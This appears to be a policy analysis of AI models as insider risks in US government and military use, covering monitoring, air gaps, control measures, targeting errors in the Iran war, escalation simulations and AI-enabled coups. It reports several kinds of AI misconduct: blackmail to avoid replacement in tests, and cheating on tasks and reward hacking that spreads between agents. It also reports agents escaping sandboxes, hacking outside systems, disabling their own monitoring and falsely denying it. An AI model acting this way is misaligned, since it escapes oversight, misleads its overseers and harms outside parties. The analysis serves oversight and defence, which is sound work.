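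Before granting a clearance, investigators look into an applicant's debts, foreign contacts and past conduct. The comparable evidence for a model is its test results. These are better evidence in one respect, because testers can put a model in the same situation a thousand times. But the results apply only to the version tested. An employee with 20 years of good service will probably behave much the same in the next year, while a new version of a model may arrive within months and behave differently.

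Motive is another difference. After a leak, investigators ask who needed money or had a grievance. With a model, they may find no motive, only an ambiguous instruction or some accident of training. The threat of prison presumably does not deter a model. But a model has no private life, and an agency that keeps good records can read every word it wrote.

The most important difference between a human insider and a misaligned model is that an agency runs many copies of the same model. Suppose 1,000 employees each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being disloyal. On average one is disloyal, and the chance that all are is practically zero. Now suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a hidden flaw, and the agency runs 1,000 copies of it. The average number of flawed copies is again one, but there is a 99.9% chance that no copy has the flaw and a 0.1% chance that every copy does.

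Shared flaws weaken one of the oldest protections against insiders, the rule that two people must approve a dangerous action. For the employees above, the chance that both approvers are disloyal is 1 in a million. If a second copy of a model checks the first and shares any flaw it has, the chance that both are flawed stays at 1 in 1,000. A model from another developer would be a better checker, although models trained on similar data may share some flaws.

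Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another while they work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check, with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

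Rejection by an AI reviewer did not undo a cheat's effect, since 34% of the agents that saw a rejected cheat still cheated. The habit also carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a fresh problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

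The agents were told that passing work is accepted, and some may have taken this as permission. If so, the rates are a poor forecast for an agency with stricter instructions. The comparisons between groups are more reliable, because Vaid varied what the agents saw. They suggest that removing one bad agent, as an agency would dismiss one employee, is not enough if other agents still read its work in a shared folder.

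### Evidence from tests

The best-known early test is Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, which the memorandum cites on blackmail. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of email at a fictional company. A model could learn from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs.

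Critics object that such scenarios are contrived, and they are largely right about this one, because the researchers deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. In a variant that asked Claude to consider whether it was in a test, Claude resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was a test. A model may therefore behave quite differently in a test than at work, and here the test made the model look safer. The memorandum warns that behaviour in adversarial tests does not necessarily carry over to deployment. It also cites 2026 system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic on sabotage, but those are developers' accounts of their own products.

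Newer outside tests use more ordinary work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often agents cheat to complete everyday tasks. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

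| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | Faisal |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
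| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | Faisal |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | Faisal |

Small differences in the table mean little. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it could be better or worse than several of the models near it. The large differences are harder to dismiss, and they matter to the Pentagon, which buys from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Google's own models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so an agency learns little about an agent from its developer's name and needs to know the version. The Pentagon has not published a list of the versions on its classified networks. Faisal notes that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to developers, though Gray Swan says it pays for the public ones itself.

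The scenarios give agents chances to cheat, so the rates at an agency should be lower. But staff ran 180,000 agent sessions a week on GenAI.mil in spring 2026, and even a hundredth of Gemini 4 Neon's rate would mean about 144 cases a week. Most would probably be trivial, such as a draft that skipped some of its source documents.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in tests of hacking ability. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the models had to find hidden strings of text in simulated systems, under clear rules. All five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes used shortcuts or prohibited actions, and GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%.

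AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes more serious conduct. Before OpenAI released the model, the institute gave it a cybersecurity exercise in a fully simulated environment and turned off the classifiers that normally block attacks. Unprompted, GPT-6 Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked software that outside organisations relied on. It did this more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

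This is hard to reconcile with GPT-6.2 Astra's place at the top of Gray Swan's table, but the two tests differ. GPT-6.2 is a later version, and deleting files to save space is very different from a hacking exercise. The British test was also stricter because it ran without classifiers. That condition may be more relevant to a government customer, since an agency whose filters have been loosened for lawful hacking work relies more on how the model behaves without them.

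### What agents have done on real systems

In 2026 agents also crossed limits on real systems, which weakens the objection that the scenarios are contrived. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents from both companies had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal wrote that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer.

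The incident with the fullest public timeline involved a government system. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurer. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, taken passwords or kept a way back in, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

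OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, so this was not a government deployment. The agent was an outsider to Services Australia. The case is useful here mainly for the time it took anyone to notice:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
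| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia staff see the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |

OpenAI found the breach nearly eight weeks after it happened, by searching "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It took that long even though OpenAI had the logs and expertise in its own model, and the Hugging Face attack had given it a strong reason to look. An agency with an air-gapped copy of a model would have fewer runs to search, but also far fewer people who could interpret them. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

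Two October cases, in which OpenAI agents weakened the monitoring meant to detect misalignment, are closer to what an insider-risk officer would fear. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes one agent that turned off alerts to the security team during a repair because it interpreted an earlier instruction about not sending messages too broadly. Another removed a monitoring tool while moving a program to a new setup, then told the user that it had not. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards.

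OpenAI thought the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning too much determination to finish the job, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that both cases arose in internal coding work and that OpenAI did not rate them among its most severe. The false denial is the most worrying detail, and it misled anyone relying on the answer, whatever its cause. It may have been an attempt at concealment, but models also make mistakes about what they have done, and one sentence is not enough to tell which this was.

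Anthropic disclosed similar conduct on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

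Reports from ordinary users describe similar behaviour. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts, sorted by an AI classifier. The largest named category is overeagerness, at 43.4%, while destructive actions make up 17.2% and hidden backdoors 0.4%. The classifier rated 121 cases as severe. The collection suggests what kind of misbehaviour people notice, but it can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, because the reports are unverified and it doesn't show how many sessions went well.

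In these incidents, the agents behaved more like reckless employees than spies, mostly doing something forbidden to finish an assigned task. Official definitions of insider risk cover both kinds of behavior, but the memorandum's human examples are mostly spies, such as Robert Hanssen, the FBI official who passed secrets to an adversary. An agency that looked only for signs of disloyalty would miss most of what agents have done. None of the public incidents happened on a classified network, though an agency might well keep such an incident secret.

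### What air gaps and activity logs can stop

An air gap is an obstacle to some of the behaviours in the memorandum, because a model on an isolated network cannot email a journalist, break into a foreign company or copy itself to a rented server. The Hugging Face attack is only weak evidence against air gaps, because the agents' test environment was meant to be offline but evidently had some route out, and a physically separate network should have none. People have got around air gaps by carrying files out, as the Army analyst Chelsea Manning did, but a model would need a person to carry them.

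A misaligned model could also do harm without sending anything outside the network. It could slant its analysis, for instance by leaving out reports that contradict its earlier conclusions. The result would look like any other summary, and the air gap would not protect its readers, because they are on the same side of it as the model.

An agent that writes software for a classified system can sabotage the code by introducing a flaw, without sending data anywhere. An agent trying only to pass its tests could introduce a flaw without intending sabotage, by making a safety check report success when the check had not run. Engineers might find the flaw months later, perhaps after copying the code to other systems.

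Air gaps also don't separate secrets within a network. Agencies divide their most sensitive information into compartments, which only named people may read. An assistant that serves two compartments could put a fact from one into a summary for the other. Officials call this a spill. The fact stays inside the network but reaches someone without permission to read it, who might be a spy. The usual defence is to give the assistant only the permissions of whoever is asking. This is harder to maintain if the assistant keeps notes from earlier work.

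Defenders of the present system have a serious answer to the memorandum, since US policy already requires agencies to monitor what users do on all classified networks. The logs would probably record a model's actions along with those of human users. No comparable rule applies inside an AI company.

Insider-threat programmes built around people look for unusual human behaviour, such as an analyst opening thousands of files at night. An AI agent may do that every night as part of its job. If it works through an employee's account, its actions may also be logged as the employee's, which could put an innocent person under investigation. Nor can investigators tell from a log of opened files that a summary left out the most important one. To be useful against a misaligned model, monitoring has to cover the model's instructions, outputs and tool use, and someone has to compare these with the task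 it was given.

### An agent that classifies documents

A hypothetical case based on the Pentagon's pilot of AI-managed classification shows how a misaligned model could cause harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent labels 10,000 documents a day. Documents it labels unclassified go to an ordinary network, and the rest stay on a secret one. Officials check a random 1% of the labels, and the agency tunes the agent to minimize the number they overturn.

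The agent may then learn to avoid corrections instead of labelling accurately. Suppose that officials seldom question a low label on a dull-looking maintenance report, and the agent starts to give such reports low labels whenever it is unsure. One of them reveals how many aircraft at a base cannot fly. That report crosses the air gap through the official channel for releasing documents, without anyone breaking the network's rules and without the agent having any goal of helping an enemy.

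If the agent wrongly lowers 1 label in 2,000, it makes five such errors a day. The officials check 100 documents a day and would find one of these errors about every 20 days on average. By then, about 100 documents would be on the wrong network.

People might do no better on average. If 200 officials each labelled 50 documents a day and made errors at the same rate, they would also release five a day. Their errors would be scattered over many subjects, while the agent's would all concern aircraft maintenance, and a foreign analyst who collected the documents it released could work out the readiness of a whole fleet. However, once the agency found the agent's first error, it could run every past maintenance report through a different model and find most of the others within days. It could not easily find the officials' errors this way. Some of the documents the agent released would already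 have been read by then.

The tools of insider-risk programmes would not catch this agent early. It has no background to check, and its activity log would show it reading and labelling documents, as it should. Limits on authority would help more. The agency could let the agent raise a document's classification by itself but require a person to approve any reduction. The agent's remaining errors would then come from overclassifying documents, which can also do harm, because a commander might never see a warning that the agent had restricted. The agency could also score the agent on documents whose labels experts had agreed in advance, so that it no longer scored better by avoiding corrections.

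### The three recommendations

The memorandum recommends that agencies test models adversarially in the setting where they will work, monitor them continuously, and keep improving controls that prevent harm even when a model attempts it. These are sensible counterparts to vetting, watching and restricting people. Apollo develops such tests and would probably gain if agencies followed the first recommendation, but the incidents of 2026 support it.

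Adversarial testing has to use the version of the model that the agency will install, with the same tools and refusals. That requires a copy of the mission system, realistic but invented secrets, and testers with clearances. It also takes many runs. If a model misbehaves in none of 3,000 runs, testers can be about 95% confident that its true rate of misbehavior in those conditions is below 1 in 1,000. Testers would have to repeat at least some of this work for each new version or added tool, and the Pentagon is short of both testers and secure computing power. Even a perfect score would be weaker evidence of safety if the model could tell that it was being tested.

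**Continuous monitoring**, as the memorandum describes it, would report misaligned actions and block them promptly. The monitor on Claude Gov could not block anything. An agency would need cleared staff who could act on an alarm at any hour. It would also need a monitor that the agent has no permission to alter, which is a lesson from OpenAI's two October cases. In December 2026, AISI reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. It also reported that no other method can yet fully replace reading that reasoning. If the monitor can read everything, the agency would have to vet it as another insider.

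**Control measures** are meant to limit the harm when testing and monitoring fail. An agency gives an agent only the access its current task requires, has a person approve irreversible actions, and keeps earlier versions of files. These measures slow agents down, and speed is the main reason agencies want agents. If a commander's staff approve 500 requests a day without reading them, their approval provides no protection, so an agency would have to require it only for the few actions that could do serious harm.

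The memorandum also calls for agencies to decide in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, and to have procedures for containing it, revoking its permissions and reviewing the case. An agency can suspend a single employee, but with a model it has to decide whether one bad act disqualifies one agent, every agent with the same instructions or every copy of that version. If the fault lies in the training, only disqualifying every copy would be safe, but that could leave all of Maven's users without the language model in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon needed more than half a year to move most of its classified work off Claude. An agency can credibly threaten to revoke a model's access only if it has another developer's model already approved and running, or staff who still know how to do the work themselves.

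## Harm without misalignment: error, escalation and abuse of state power

A model can contribute to great harm while doing exactly what its users want. It may pass on an error in its data to people too rushed to check it, give a leader bad advice in a crisis, or help carry out an order that an official should never have given. Testing the model for misalignment would prevent none of this. The harm could range from a single mistaken strike to nuclear war or a lasting dictatorship.

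### Over-reliance under time pressure

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without properly checking it. It often grows as people get used to a reliable system. An officer who found nothing wrong with the last 200 recommendations has little reason to spend half an hour on the next one, especially if more are waiting.

A better system can therefore lead to more mistakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of 1,000 recommended targets are wrong and careful reviewers catch nine of the ten errors. One wrong strike goes ahead. An improved system recommends only five wrong targets, but reviewers trust it more, have less time and catch only half of the errors, so two or three wrong strikes go ahead.

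A long war adds to the pressure. A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that after about two weeks, forces have worked through their prepared targets and commanders start demanding new ones. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was trying to keep users' judgement sharp, or even tracking how AI affected it. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, says the time operators have to review each target is "exceedingly small". Witnesses also warned Congress in September that human approval may not amount to control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

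### Targeting in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials have said openly that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets.

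The role of the language model, then still Claude, is less clear. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) notes that The Wall Street Journal's report of "target identification" also mentioned intelligence assessments and simulated battle scenarios. Klare wrote that commanders could use the combined system to list targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" and instead works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. In *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News that Claude was used extensively on the battlefield but did not draw up target lists.

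The accounts may differ mainly on what counts as creating a target. Even if Claude only ranked sites that came from elsewhere, its ranking could have influenced which ones commanders looked at and struck first.

The most serious known error came on the first day, when missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children; other tolls range from 156 to more than 170. The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House rejected the mission's report. The administration has not directly accepted responsibility, but American officials have told several news outlets that US forces carried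 out the strike.

The main cause seems to have been outdated information. The school had once been part of a neighbouring military base, but a fence went up between them some time between 2013 and 2016, according to the preliminary investigation described by Defense One. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike. Investigators found that the military missed the analyst's note and that its systems did not share information with one another, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder.

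AI's part in the strike remains an allegation. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had put the school on the list of recommended targets because military records still labelled it a Revolutionary Guard facility. They also said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that civilian-harm specialists, whose team had lost staff, never assessed the site. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) repeated these claims. Earlier, however, officials had told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had reported that planners would have selected a fixed site like this in advance from intelligence and satellite images.

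Both versions could be true. People may have failed to correct the record, and Maven may then have passed the error on quickly and made it look as if it had been checked. Even so, planners working by hand from the same records might also have chosen the site, so it is uncertain how much difference Maven made. No public evidence shows that a language model picked the school. O'Connor reported that by 26 November, nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

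Better software might have saved the school by bringing the analyst's note to the planners' attention. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up these errors if it merely copies existing tasks. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. Mistakes on this scale also happened before modern AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

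An error like Minab is grave but limited. Many such errors could kill thousands of people over a long war, but each strike is a separate event, and commanders can correct the records or stop using the system. A mistake could be catastrophic if it set off a much larger war or convinced a nuclear power that it was under attack.

### AI Now's case against general-purpose models

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argues that language models should not be used for targeting at all. Khlaaf, its chief scientist, thinks the argument over companies' red lines distracts from a more basic problem, which is that generative AI makes things up and is therefore too inaccurate for targeting. She said its accuracy is often around 50%.

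AI Now Institute quotes her as saying that a "human-in-the-loop" is "not always a meaningful mitigation", because a reviewer cannot go through the thousands of pieces of data behind a recommendation. It also quotes her as calling speed a "cover for indiscriminate targeting". On PBS, she gave the example of an Air Force targeting model that performed far worse than the 90% accuracy its users believed it had.

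Her second objection concerns security. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2024) argued that commercial models give enemies new ways to attack military systems. Companies train these models on huge amounts of public text, which an adversary could try to poison. It also warned that personal information in the training data could help other countries build surveillance and targeting tools, and concluded that it may be necessary to keep military systems completely separate from commercial models.

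The accuracy argument is the weaker of the two. A single percentage means little across tasks as different as summarising a report and identifying a building, and models have improved greatly since the early studies. The Air Force example involved computer vision, not a language model. However, nobody has published an error rate for a current frontier model in targeting. *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the legal blog Opinio Juris, argues that the military should test whether such systems are fit for purpose in the conditions where people will use them. But Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), published in War on the Rocks, says that no part of the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale it needs.

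The Pentagon replies that AI informs commanders, who remain responsible, in line with its rule that people select all targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that AI helps leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Responsibility gives commanders a reason to be careful, since they, unlike machines, can be court-martialled. But it doesn't give them time, or a way to see that a record is ten years old. Responsibility also means less if the public doesn't learn the result of an investigation, and it has not yet learned the result of the one into Minab.

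### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied escalation by letting models play the leaders of countries in invented crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early and influential example, a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues. Each game simulated 14 days and had eight "nation agents", all run by a language model. It began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the agents chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to war. All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to the use of nuclear weapons, with no predictable pattern.

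The models of 2024 are now long out of date, but newer ones have also escalated. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model went through three stages:

1. It assessed the situation and its opponent.
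2. It predicted what the opponent would do next.
3. It chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which did not have to match.

Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, described only in words, that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally a random "accident" replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and only the affected side knew.

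The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each of four levels of escalation. Each percentage is based on only 14 results, counting a game between two copies of the same model twice.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
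| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column can mislead because both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidental. Each time, it had chosen a lower level and an accident raised it to the highest. Gemini started the only deliberate all-out war, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game it spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, then chose a broad nuclear campaign as the deadline approached. Payne notes that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios might explain part of the difference.

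Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a small compromise to surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest action the models took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices.

### Why the simulations may not transfer

No person made decisions in these games. A government would more likely use a model to summarise reports or suggest options, and a leader could reject its advice. No frontier model is publicly known to be in the chain of command for nuclear weapons. Leaders also have reasons for caution that a game can't fully reproduce, such as the fear of losing their families. *Managing Escalation* notes that a leader in a crisis may need to slow events down so that tempers can cool, while a game's fixed turns and deadlines push players to keep acting.

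The design of a game can also encourage aggression. Payne gave one of the two countries a risk-tolerant leader, so a model that took risks in that role was partly following instructions. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played the only country with nuclear weapons. A launch eliminates the other side and ends the game, so the country never faces retaliation. A model that launches in this game might act very differently against a rival that could strike back.

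In the same experiment, several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when researchers asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A refusal in a safety test may therefore be poor evidence of what a model will do when a planner asks it to run a war game, which is a normal task for military staff.

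Some of the models' habits could matter even if a person makes every decision. If a model never includes concessions among its options, every option it lists may be a form of attack, and a tired leader might not notice what is missing. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than human national-security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. A better experiment would give a model's advice to only one of two groups of officials and compare their decisions. That would measure how the advice affects people, which is what matters for most government use.

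The war in Iran suggests a slower kind of escalation. In July Cooper reportedly told his superiors that the US had mostly exhausted its list of designated targets. Feldstein argues that leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for victory. When software makes it easy to find more targets, commanders may keep adding them instead of asking whether more strikes will end the war.

A model could contribute to nuclear escalation only if it gave bad advice during a severe crisis and leaders acted on it. This is unlikely in any given year, but nuclear escalation would be catastrophic, so the risk deserves attention even at very low odds.

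### Obedient AI and the people a coup needs

A model that always follows orders could be dangerous in a different way. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-enabled coups* that even dictators need soldiers to fire weapons and civil servants to carry out decrees. Some may refuse, warn others or do the job badly, and a leader who expects this may not attempt a coup. If AI could do this work and obeyed one person or a small group, human refusal would no longer offer protection.

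If a plot needs 1,000 officials and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing and exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If AI reduces the number needed to 20, that chance rises to 82%. In practice people watch what others do, so refusal and obedience both tend to spread, but a smaller group would still be easier to select for loyalty.

Forethought, the research organisation that published the report, thinks that leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to stage such a coup, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. The report describes three dangers. An AI workforce could be loyal to institutional leaders instead of the law. A model could have a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. A few people could have sole access to AI that is better than the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development,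 strategic planning and hacking.

The argument concerns future systems more than those now on government networks. Soldiers and police officers still arrest people and hold buildings, and no government model is known to control a force that could replace them. But current models could already help a small group with administrative work, such as sorting through messages for signs of disloyalty, drafting thousands of orders or compiling lists of opponents. This work once required many officials, who might have objected.

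The report advises governments, among other things, to set principles for their own use of AI and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. The Pentagon has bought from several suppliers for its own reasons. This makes it harder for a hidden loyalty in one company's AI to control every system. It protects less against abuse by the government itself, because an official who gets a refusal from one model may be able to try another.

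A coup of this kind could be catastrophic even if few people died, because a ruler who no longer needed soldiers or officials might be very hard to remove. Smaller abuses, such as unlawful surveillance of a few journalists, would do serious but limited harm. They could also make a larger abuse easier by frightening the people who might expose it.

### Whether "all lawful purposes" is enough

The Pentagon responds to fears of abuse by saying it will use AI only for lawful purposes. The clauses OpenAI published from its classified agreement show what this limit means in practice. The company announced three red lines, but the contract states each one more narrowly.

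| Announced red line | Contract language, in brief | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons or nationals, including with purchased data | Unintended collection, and surveillance of foreigners abroad |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
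| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over of decisions that need human approval under the same rules | Decisions for which no rule requires human approval |

An amendment on 2 March 2026 made the surveillance clause much stronger. The original text barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which might have allowed monitoring with some constraints. The amendment protects "US persons", a legal term that covers citizens and permanent residents, from deliberate tracking. Its ban on using purchased data, such as phone locations from a data broker, goes beyond a promise to obey the law, because agencies can often buy such data without a warrant. The clause still depends on intent, so if an analyst studied a foreign group and the model also built profiles of Americans who had contacted the group, the department could call those profiles incidental.

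The weapons clause depends more on the government's own rules. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily require a person to approve each shot. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) pointed out that Sam Altman's promise of human responsibility was close to this policy and did not go as far as Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons.

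The meaning of "independently" is also unclear. Bloomberg reported that a team in a Pentagon drone-swarm competition was to use OpenAI's models to turn spoken commands into digital instructions. OpenAI said this was consistent with its policies. The model is only translating if an officer orders the drones to search one road, but if the order is to stop anything hostile in a valley, a system that decides what counts as hostile has taken over part of the decision. The competition was separate from the classified agreement, but a similar use under that agreement would raise the same question.

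OpenAI says a later change in the law would not weaken these limits, because the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today". The published text supports this claim best for the weapons directive, which it cites by date (25 January 2023). Elsewhere it refers to "applicable law" and "Department policy" without a date, which a government lawyer could read as whatever rules apply at the time. This could matter soon, since the president has ordered a new version of the directive. Rules can also disappear quickly, as the Biden-era ban on certain uses did in June.

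A limit based on law has advantages: it includes the Constitution and the laws of war, courts can interpret it, and officials who break it can go to prison. It works best against an official who breaks a clear rule, and gives less protection if the people using the model can also change the rule or interpret it in secret. It also doesn't guarantee competence. Attacking a military base is a lawful purpose, but the target at Minab was a school.

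### Who should draw the line

The democratic argument against letting a developer switch off a military model also applies to letting the developer limit how the model is used. If a few companies all refused the same military task, they could in effect veto a policy that voters had supported. Pete Hegseth wrote more bluntly that soldiers would never be hostage to the "ideological whims of Big Tech".

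Companies' own limits have also proved unreliable. OpenAI banned military uses until 2024, and Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in 2025, according to The Intercept. Both now sell to the Pentagon. Anyone who relied on these policies for protection would have lost much of it within two years, without a vote. Even Khlaaf, who wants stricter limits on military AI, does not want companies to set them.

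The democratic argument is convincing for ordinary defence choices, such as which weapons to buy or whether to defend an ally. It is much weaker when an official wants to use AI against the institutions that make a government democratic. An order to rig an election or arrest judges can't draw authority from voters, because its purpose is to escape their control. The argument supports Congress's authority as much as the president's, but so far the executive has written most of the rules for its own use of AI.

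Lawmakers could settle part of the dispute by passing a law with a short, public list of acts that no government model may assist, such as falsifying election results or defying a court order. Developers could then train models to refuse to help with these acts, and the refusals would rest on a law instead of a company's opinion. The list would cover only the clearest cases, and a determined government might try to have the refusals removed. But engineers asked to remove them would know they were being asked to break the law, and some might refuse.

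### Lawful coercion as the difference

Error, escalation and abuse are more dangerous in government because officials can lawfully order air strikes, tap phones and imprison people. An engineer at an AI company who trusts a bad summary might ship faulty code, and a bank that does so might lose money. Researchers who study internal use at AI companies worry that a few people inside a company could seize power, but such a group would first have to break the law or win over people who already command force. Heads of state and generals already command it, and soldiers are trained to obey.

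The usual remedies for risky internal use would therefore help only in part. A developer can test a model for hidden goals, report the results and monitor every action, but a model that faithfully helps an official abuse power could pass every check. Protection then depends on limits on the official, such as courts, inspectors, and subordinates whose help the official still needs and who remain free to refuse.
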